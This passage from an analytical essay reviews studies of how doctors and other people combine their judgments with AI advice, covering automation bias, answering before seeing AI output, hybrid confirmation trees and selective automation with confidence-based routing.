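| Managing care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult cases, correct diagnosis among ten suggestions | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, doctors also improved substantially with the AI and remained below its score.

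### Where the doctors lost ground

The dermatology study is detailed enough to trace the shortfall. Chanda and colleagues had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI tool's answer with its sources and let them revise. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 first answers:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

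Always using the tool's answer would have given 644 correct results, the 87.5% in the earlier table. The doctors finished with 608. They gained 31 over the tool by keeping a correct answer when the tool was wrong, but lost 61 by keeping a wrong answer when the tool was right. They lost another 6 by abandoning a correct answer that matched the tool's.

The doctors corrected 34% of the tool's errors and replaced 10% of its correct answers with wrong ones, so they were about three times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on the tool, which was right seven times for every error, they had to be more than seven times as likely. Their ability to tell good advice from bad was still respectable, and it would have been enough to improve on a tool that was right 70% of the time.

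Showing sources helped the doctors judge the tool's advice, but it also made some of the wrong advice much more persuasive. When the tool was right and the doctor wrong, doctors accepted the correction 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. Relying on apparent support was reasonable, since the tool was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors saw support and on 66% of the others. But when the tool was wrong and the doctor right, doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the tool's answer, and in 2 of 25 if none did.

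### Planted errors

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how well doctors resist bad advice when they know AI can make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

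If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%, which is a serious effect in doctors with recent training. Still, the doctors rejected much of the bad advice. If each planted error changed the leading diagnosis, copying ChatGPT every time would have been right in at most half of the cases, whereas the doctors' accuracy was 76.1%. They were useful reviewers of a tool that was wrong half the time, but the trial does not show that they would improve on one that is wrong once in a hundred cases. Because no group worked without AI, it also cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

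Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but they did no better on average with its help, because they gave its output too little weight.

The review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies and reported that clinicians with AI did not always beat the AI alone. Only two studies could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies of all kinds of medical AI. Most reported benefits for human-AI teams, but they usually relied on short-term measures of a single task rather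 than what happened to patients.

### The argument for leaving doctors out

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, following prescribing guidelines and managing chronic disease. They say a doctor who checks AI's work will probably make the results worse once AI is consistently better at the task. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some medical workflows by 2030.

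Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) bases its claim about doctors checking AI mainly on the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. The article also draws an analogy with chess, where computers eventually surpassed even the best human-computer teams. It predicts that the gap will widen because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it may lose skill, as some endoscopists did after working with AI in colonoscopy.

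There is substantial evidence that AI outperforms doctors on test cases. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. In studies from 2026 listed in the *Nature Medicine* comment, Google's AI produced appropriate management plans for 95% of first visits by simulated patients, against 72% for primary care doctors. OpenAI's o1 gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 real emergency cases, against 55.3% for doctors. These 2026 comparisons did not include doctors working with the AI, so they support the claim that AI alone does better than doctors alone but don't show how a doctor's involvement would change the AI's results.

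The claim that doctors make the AI worse is less certain. The review of 52 studies, as quoted, found that teams failed to beat AI, so they may have done just as well. The meta-analysis did find an average loss, but in more than 95% of its human-AI systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Its results are a good reason to doubt that giving a doctor a veto over every case will raise accuracy. They are much less relevant to arrangements where the doctor and the AI handle different parts of the work, or where the doctor sees only selected cases.

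Three of the four authors have business interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which offers AI-based primary care. Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion column, notes that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare. All three could benefit from rules that let AI practise without a doctor, which is a reason to check their choice of evidence. But Vaccaro and colleagues, their central source, declared no such interests.

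### Replies from doctors

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji replied that doing better on a measurable step of care does not guarantee better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The AI in that trial assisted clinicians, so the result is as much a warning about hybrid care as about AI alone. The essay he was replying to acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. It does cite one trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

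Written cases distort the comparison in two ways. They overstate the AI's ability, because a clinician has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant findings and written them down. Goh and colleagues give this as one reason not to read their result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor. Written cases also remove much of what a doctor could add, since she and the AI read the same text. A doctor who lowers the AI's score on written cases might raise it in a clinic, but these trials can't show how often that would happen.

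The American Medical Association rejects the essay's premise more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that he doesn't think simply performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. This may well be true, and it's an argument for keeping doctors in medicine, but it doesn't show that they should have the final word on a diagnosis.

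### Combining answers without a final veto

Adding doctors' opinions to AI's can improve accuracy when nobody has to decide whom to trust. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases, each with a known correct diagnosis. The researchers combined existing diagnoses from doctors and five AI models into simulated groups. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the individual doctors, but mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding one AI model to a group of doctors improved accuracy, as did adding a doctor to a group of models.

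The gain came from doctors and AI models making different errors. When the models failed, doctors often knew the answer. The benefit was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses, probably because wrong answers to such questions tend to differ from one another while correct answers match. If one model suggests lupus, another suggests Lyme disease and two doctors independently suggest sarcoidosis, the doctors' agreement is evidence for sarcoidosis even if each doctor is less accurate than either model.

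The doctors in these simulated groups never saw the AI's answer, so they didn't have to choose between it and their own. The study shows that their independent judgments contained useful information, which often went unused in the trials with a final veto. Doctors' judgments will add less as models solve more of the cases that only doctors used to get right. A hospital using this method would have to pay for independent opinions, perhaps several per patient, and combine them using a rule. Its doctors would still form their own diagnoses, but none could overrule the result.

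## Experiments that make people judge for themselves

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice tend to reject more of its mistakes but also more of its corrections. Whether they end up more accurate depends on how often the AI is wrong and how readily they reconsider when its answer differs from theirs.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meal photographs, 199 participants worked with a simulated AI that recognised the ingredient highest in carbohydrates 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation from the start followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using one of three cognitive forcing designs, such as answering before seeing the suggestion, followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI got 49% of the same cases right, so the forcing designs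 recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

Overall accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without, compared with 42% for people who had no AI. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time. Anyone who always copied the AI's choice of ingredient would have scored 75%.

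The results of the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most, which suggests that such designs may be hard to keep in use. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

### What people do when the AI disagrees

People who give their own answer before seeing AI advice can become reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight recorded their own before seeing them. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number that differed from the AI's. Their final accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone.

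Radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, on findings that radiologists seldom dispute. When the AI was right about such findings, those who answered first scored 94%, compared with 96% for the others. At those rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases. With so few radiologists, though, differences this small could be due to chance.

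People comparing faces were much more willing to reconsider. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer on screen. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When they answered first, they were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. The published breakdown implies that they were right 92.3% of the time when they saw the AI's answer from the start, but the difference was not statistically significant.

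The same breakdown shows that they slightly outperformed the AI by accepting about 59% of its correct objections and only 16% of its incorrect ones. Comparing faces may suit this design because someone who learns that the AI disagrees can look at the two photographs again.

But the design gave people no warning when they made the same mistake as the AI, which happened on about a quarter of the AI's errors. As a result, people who answered first were less accurate than the others when the AI was wrong and more accurate when it was right, the reverse of the usual pattern. In two further experiments, Kokje and colleagues let people choose when to see the AI's answer or a score for how similar the faces were. Neither option improved overall accuracy.

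The best evidence for having people answer before they see AI advice comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment in which physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis, less accurate when it came with the clinical information, and least accurate with no advice. Those who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Thinking aloud may have made the physicians more careful than they would be in a busy clinic. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong AI support made people judge defendants less accurately, particularly if they saw it before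 forming their own view.

### Doctor first or AI first

A randomised trial with 70 doctors gives little reason to think that the doctor should always go first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same written cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The trial's version of GPT-4 was instructed to present its own analysis alongside the doctor's, point out disagreements, and criticise both. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

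Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion after theirs, and 85% when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it. The three-point gap between the two orders could also be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a ten-point gap. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors did 8.9% better when the AI went first, with a confidence interval from 1.1% to 16%.

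Doctors who judged a case first still learned something from the AI. After they saw its opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the doctor-first order, because doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the tool along with the case. The AI had instructions to ignore those answers, but they seem to have influenced it anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first, so part of the second opinion repeated the doctor's own answers. In a better test, the AI would finish its analysis before receiving the doctor's answers, and the doctor would see that analysis only after she had answered.

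### The hybrid confirmation tree

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a doctor and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor judges the case independently and her answer is final, so neither doctor has to change her mind.

*Beyond AI advice* compares this method with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Two datasets concern skin cancer, and two concern growths seen during colonoscopy, one with expert doctors and one with less experienced ones. The others cover beer reviews, book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders will be rearrested. The researchers took judgments that people had made without AI, paired them in every possible way, and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI.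 They did not test the tree with live participants.

The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with an interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The intervals for four of the individual datasets include zero. The simple average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points. The pooled figure is probably higher because the rearrest data, where the gain was 5.8 points, supplied well over half of the cases.

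The gain came from cases where the AI contradicted the first person:

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tiebreaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People adopted correct advice that contradicted their own answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. People who have already reached an answer tend to keep it when they get advice. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to protect and only needs to be good at judging the case, not at judging advice.

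In the second row, where the AI was wrong, advised people kept 80% of their correct answers, but tiebreakers preserved only 47%. In 100 typical cases, the tree gains about eight correct answers from the first row and loses about four from the second. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the tree was right 12 percentage points less often than advised people and 17 points less often than people with no AI. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

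Explaining the AI's answer usually didn't close the gap. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equally well in two and worse in three. Three of the 11 wins are weaker evidence, because the people in those comparisons saw only highlighted words or examples, not the AI's verdict. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, and tiebreakers who barely beat chance will reject many of the AI's correct answers.

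How well the tree works therefore depends on who breaks the ties. It scored 5.6 to 17 points higher than giving the first person AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of participants, but 1 to 3.3 points lower when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. A hospital could let junior doctors judge every case first and send only the disagreements to a senior colleague.

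### When the AI does better alone

The tree can beat AI advice and still do worse than the AI. Write h for the accuracy of each person and a for the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it.

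The limit that follows from this formula is this text's own calculation. For people who are right 80% of the time, the tree's accuracy comes to 0.64 + 0.32a. That is higher than a only while a is below 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. For any level of human accuracy above chance, the tree beats the AI while

a / (1 − a) < (h / (1 − h))².

The square appears because the tree overrules the AI only when two people independently reject its answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time has 4 to 1 odds of being right. If two such people agree against the AI, their combined odds are 16 to 1, enough to overrule an AI with lower odds.

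| Accuracy of each person | AI alone is better above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

With the doctor who is right 80% of the time and the tool that is right 90% of the time, the tree would be right 92.8% of the time, provided the tiebreaker is as good as the doctor. This is real complementarity, because the combination beats a tool that is clearly better than either doctor. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the tree would be right only 95.7% of the time, which means about 33 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients than the tool would make alone.

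The limit is lower when the doctors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are still right 80% of the time, but the second is also wrong about half of the patients the first gets wrong, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital. They are both right about 70% of patients and both wrong about 10%, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 7 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. The AI now does better alone once it is right more than 87.5% of the time. With the 90% tool, the tree's accuracy falls from 92.8% to 88%, which is lower than the tool's own accuracy.

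Errors that people share with the AI also reduce accuracy, because two doctors will seldom both catch a mistake that they are inclined to make themselves. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers were right in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right but only 47% of those where it was wrong, which suggests that the cases that misled the AI were often hard for people too. The rounded averages imply that, compared with using the AI alone, the tree changed about six right answers to wrong ones in every 100 cases and corrected about six wrong ones, so it roughly matched the AI's accuracy of 77%.

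*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlations directly in six datasets, only one of which, the deepfake videos, is also among the ten. People agreed with one another and with the AI more than their accuracy alone would explain. The tree did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets, even on a different set of rearrest predictions, where the AI was only slightly better than people. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off for a positive answer to suit the tree, so the comparison did not favour the AI.

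An adjustable cut-off is useful where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In cancer screening, a hospital could set the AI to flag more images as suspicious, so that more patients need two doctors to clear them. But in these datasets, the AI alone offered a similar range of choices with fewer errors.

### The cost in time and staff

Answering first adds little time. *Who Goes First?* found no difference in the time radiologists spent on each image. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took about a minute longer per case when they went first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded, the difference rose to about a minute and a half and was significant.

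The tree needs more people than giving one person AI advice does. In the ten datasets, a second person had to break the tie in 20% to 49% of cases. A hospital where one doctor now works with AI advice would need that many extra judgments, and its doctors would lose any time the advice saved them, because they would all have to work without it. The tree seems to save work where several people already judge each case, as when two radiologists read each mammogram independently, which European guidelines recommend. In Berger and colleagues' six datasets, the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote of up to three people and was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate.

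Doctors and AI tools will still disagree as the tools improve. If doctors are right 80% of the time and the tool 99%, and their errors are independent, they disagree about 206 of every 1,000 patients. The tool is wrong about only 8 of these. If a second doctor who is also right 80% of the time settled the disagreements, she would correct about 6 of the tool's 8 errors but wrongly overrule it in about 40 of the other 198 cases. Just to match the tool's accuracy, she would have to be right in more than 96% of the disagreements. A hospital with such a specialist might still want her opinion, but she would spend most of her time confirming that the tool was right and her colleague wrong.

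### Skill after the session ends

Buçinca and colleagues' participants worked for about 15 minutes and Everett and colleagues' doctors for an hour, which is too short to show how answering first would affect a doctor over the years. It might keep her in practice, or she might learn to type a quick guess so that she could see the AI's answer.

Withholding AI advice could also keep people from learning from it. In two field experiments where novices diagnosed lung cancer, He, Li and colleagues (2025, *Tool and Tutor?*) found that AI input during training and earlier practice can improve later diagnoses made without AI. Studies would need to follow people for months to show whether such gains last.

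The tree depends especially heavily on unaided skill, and its tests used judgments from people who had no AI or tiebreaker to fall back on. In regular use, a doctor who knows that the AI and the tiebreaker will catch her mistakes may take less care. If that lowered both doctors' accuracy from 80% to 70%, the AI alone would be more accurate than the tree once it was right more than 84% of the time, instead of 94%.

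## Experiments that reserve selected cases for people

Selective automation lets an AI decide the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to people. In a large fact-checking experiment, it was more accurate than either the AI alone or people who had AI advice on every case. But the researchers estimate that a newer AI would remove most of the gain.

### When to automate a case

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the truth after each statement. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

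The researchers calibrated these probabilities, adjusting them to match how often the statements were true. Of the statements rated 80%, about 80% are true. If a statement has probability x of being true, an AI deciding alone answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. It is right 80% of the time on statements rated 80%, and 90% of the time on statements rated 10%.

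V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The AI should decide the case whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

Suppose people who see a rating of 90% are right 85% of the time. Leaving those statements to them would produce five fewer correct answers in every hundred than following the AI. Someone who weighed all the evidence properly would at least match the AI, so when people do worse, they must be overruling it on evidence that isn't strong enough.

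Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) by having 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. At x = 50%, where the AI's answer is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. They did worse than the AI when x was below 33% or above 69%. This fits the override arithmetic, since people need much stronger evidence to overrule the AI when its confidence is high.

V(x) also shows whether people should see the AI's probability rating for the cases they decide. People were right about 73% of the time when the rating was 24%, and 79% of the time when it was 81%. If half the statements had one rating and half the other, people who saw the ratings would average 76%. If they knew only that the average rating was about 52%, they would score about 63%. Because the whole curve bends upwards, showing the exact rating is best for any case left to a person. In other settings, a confident rating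 might discourage effort so much that hiding it would be better.

### Five ways to divide the work

The researchers then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which took no human time.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its rating | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
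| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its rating | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything with a three-level "stoplight" rating | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything with the exact rating | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. People who received its advice on every statement scored a point lower, as usually happens when people have the final say. Selective automation beat the AI by 1.6 points, so it achieved complementarity, and it took less than half as much human time as giving advice on every case.

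Almost all of this gain came from choosing who decided each case. Showing people the AI's rating on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A rating between 33% and 69% gives a person little information. The stoplight sorted statements into three groups and showed each group's average probability (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than a colour. For statements that people had to decide anyway, it worked as well as the exact rating.

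The researchers also calculated the accuracy of the best possible formula for combining each person's answer with the AI's rating. It reached 75.3%, barely more than selective automation. This suggests that collecting a human answer on every statement would have been mostly wasted effort. But the people in this calculation had already seen the AI's rating, so it does not directly test designs that ask people to answer before seeing it.

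### Why people overruled a confident AI

Participants gave the AI's information roughly the right weight but overrated their own. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that weighing all the evidence correctly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting participants' overconfidence in their own information would have added 1.7 of these points, and correcting their distrust of the AI would have added 0.1.

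In Moehring's earlier work with radiologists, the main problem was instead that they distrusted the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but worse at judging themselves. If so, seeing the AI's track record might help radiologists, but the fact-checkers would have needed to see their own track records.

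People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated 100% than on one rated 50%. This did little harm overall, although people's own information became slightly less accurate on statements that the AI rated below 25%. The median participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, with a bonus at stake on each answer, so the experiment can't show how much effort people would make after a year of seeing confident ratings that are nearly always right.

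### What happens when the AI improves

Once V(x) is known, researchers can estimate the effect of a better AI without running the experiment again. They need only the new AI's ratings. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access and 5,000 of the statements:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
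| People decide everything with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over AI alone, before rounding | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

With GPT-4o, people would decide 455 of every 1,000 statements and add about 23 correct answers. With Sol, they would decide 139 and add about 4, so each extra correct answer would take about 35 human decisions instead of 20. Most statements still left to people have ratings near the cut-offs, where a person is only slightly more accurate than the AI.

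Giving people the final say on every statement is estimated to raise accuracy slightly with GPT-4o but lower it by 3.4 points with Sol, a loss of 34 correct answers per 1,000 statements.

Even the estimated gain of 0.4 points may be too high. The estimate assumes that people are equally accurate on statements with a given rating, whichever AI produced it. But the participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which gave them information it lacked. Sol can search too, which removes that advantage, as the camera in the car park did in the hospital example. The statements Sol still rates as doubtful are probably ones that a search doesn't settle, so people may be right less than 62% of the time on those it rates at 50%.

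Errors in the answer key add to the uncertainty. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed mistakes and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and a cleaner answer key might leave fewer cases for people. But the same rule might leave more cases for specialists, because a doctor who has examined the patient may have a much higher V(x) than an online volunteer with a search engine.

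### Telling people that the AI is unsure

The estimates also assume that people who receive a difficult case judge it as well as they otherwise would. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI rated the likelihood of each condition. For half of the clinicians, the researchers replaced ratings that were likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you".

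| On conditions where the AI's rating was likely to mislead | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| AI rating shown | 50% | 41% |
| AI rating withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap to 62% could be due to chance. But the clinicians missed clearly more treatments than they did without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood the message didn't mean the condition was absent. Perhaps the ratings still on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions. In the fact-checking experiment, where the AI left the whole statement for people to judge, they did about as well as V(x) predicted. It may therefore be safer to leave the entire diagnosis to a doctor than to withhold one of several ratings.

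Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to find the AI's wrong ratings and withheld all of them, along with a few correct ones. This would be harder in a hospital, where the tool would have to estimate which of its ratings were wrong. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before recovered all of the lost accuracy, which suggests that practice may help, but they also differed from the others in age and training.

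Messages can also tell people when to defer. In a 2026 question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams failed to use correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with a correct one. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends pointing out cases where the AI is confident and the user has historically struggled.

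### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Bad confidence scores do more damage under selective automation than when a person has a final veto, because no person looks at the cases the AI decides. An overconfident AI decides cases that a person would have judged better, while an underconfident one gives people cases that it would have judged better itself.

A model's confidence score can be accurate on one task and misleading on another. In a small audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, asking each question three times. Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right only about 82% of the time. Nearly all its answers had confidence scores of 90 or more, so a rule that automated those answers would have sent almost none of the errors to a person. On an easier test of reading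 charts, Sol also averaged 98% confidence and was right 97% of the time.

Recalibration solves only part of this problem. If an AI reports 98% confidence and is right 82% of the time, its owner can treat 98% as 82%. But if nearly every answer has the same score, the corrected score still doesn't show which cases should go to a person. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o's ratings because they had thousands of statements with known answers and the ratings varied widely. A hospital would need confirmed diagnoses from similar patients, and new ones after each software update. Without random checks of the automated cases, it might not notice that the scores had become unreliable.

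How well confidence matches accuracy also has to be measured separately for each model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that invited false confidence, such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel was. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. The worst, one of Google's more recent models at the time, scored 0.367.

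In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to report its confidence accurately cut the rate of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence by more than 90%. Most of the remaining errors came with low confidence, so a routing rule could have sent them to people. Some errors will still come with high confidence, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that people may need explanations or other evidence to catch them. The same paper found that a confidence-based rule gave the highest accuracy on one task.

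An employer might overstate the AI's confidence to stop people overruling it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI reported 100% whenever its real rating was 75% or more, and exaggerated low ratings in a similar way. If people took the ratings at face value, accuracy would reach 74.7%. Once they learned what the ratings really meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest ratings, because the exaggeration hides useful differences between cases. Exaggerated ratings could also distort people's confidence in their own answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that this confidence moves towards the AI's stated confidence, which makes some people worse at judging when they are right.

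### A job made of hard cases

Selective automation changes the kind of work people do as well as the amount. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them, taking an average of 39 seconds each, compared with 67 seconds for the others. At those speeds, automating the normal examinations would remove 57% of the readings but only about 43% of the reading time. The study estimates that screening would still find 16.7% more cancers than it did without the AI. Regulation may prevent such automation for now. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, European guidelines and the EU's AI Act currently allow AI to replace at most one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram.

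The cases left to people are often hard for them too. *The Gray Area* (2026) reports that Reddit moderators dispute about one moderation decision in seven, often over trolling or harassment, and that AI models also do worse on the disputed cases. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right about 64% of the time on the statements left to them. A manager who compared that figure with the AI's accuracy on easy cases might conclude that the staff were useless, even though they were improving the overall result.

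Hard cases may also be more tiring. ICMI, a call-centre industry body, describes a centre that receives 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, until AI handles 60% of them. If the remaining calls averaged nine minutes, the work would fall by only 40%. Staff would also lose the short, simple calls that gave them a break between difficult ones. In *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), psychologists similarly say that easy tasks give the mind time to recover. This is plausible, but it is expert opinion, not a measurement of how people fare in such jobs.

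An employer could reserve some easier cases for people. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right 79% of the time on statements rated 81%, so giving them 100 of these would mean about two fewer correct answers. That loss might be acceptable for a more bearable job, and people's answers would also provide a check on the AI. The loss would be larger if the AI were nearly perfect on those cases and people still overruled it.

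Pay could rise for those who keep such jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that wages rose and employment fell when automation removed an occupation's less expert tasks, and that the reverse happened when it removed the expert ones. MIT Sloan gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value once GPS arrived. The data cover 1980 to 2018, when machines mostly took over routine work. Selective automation removes the cases the AI is confident about, and as AI improves, those will include more that used to require an expert.

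## Experiments with people checking AI output

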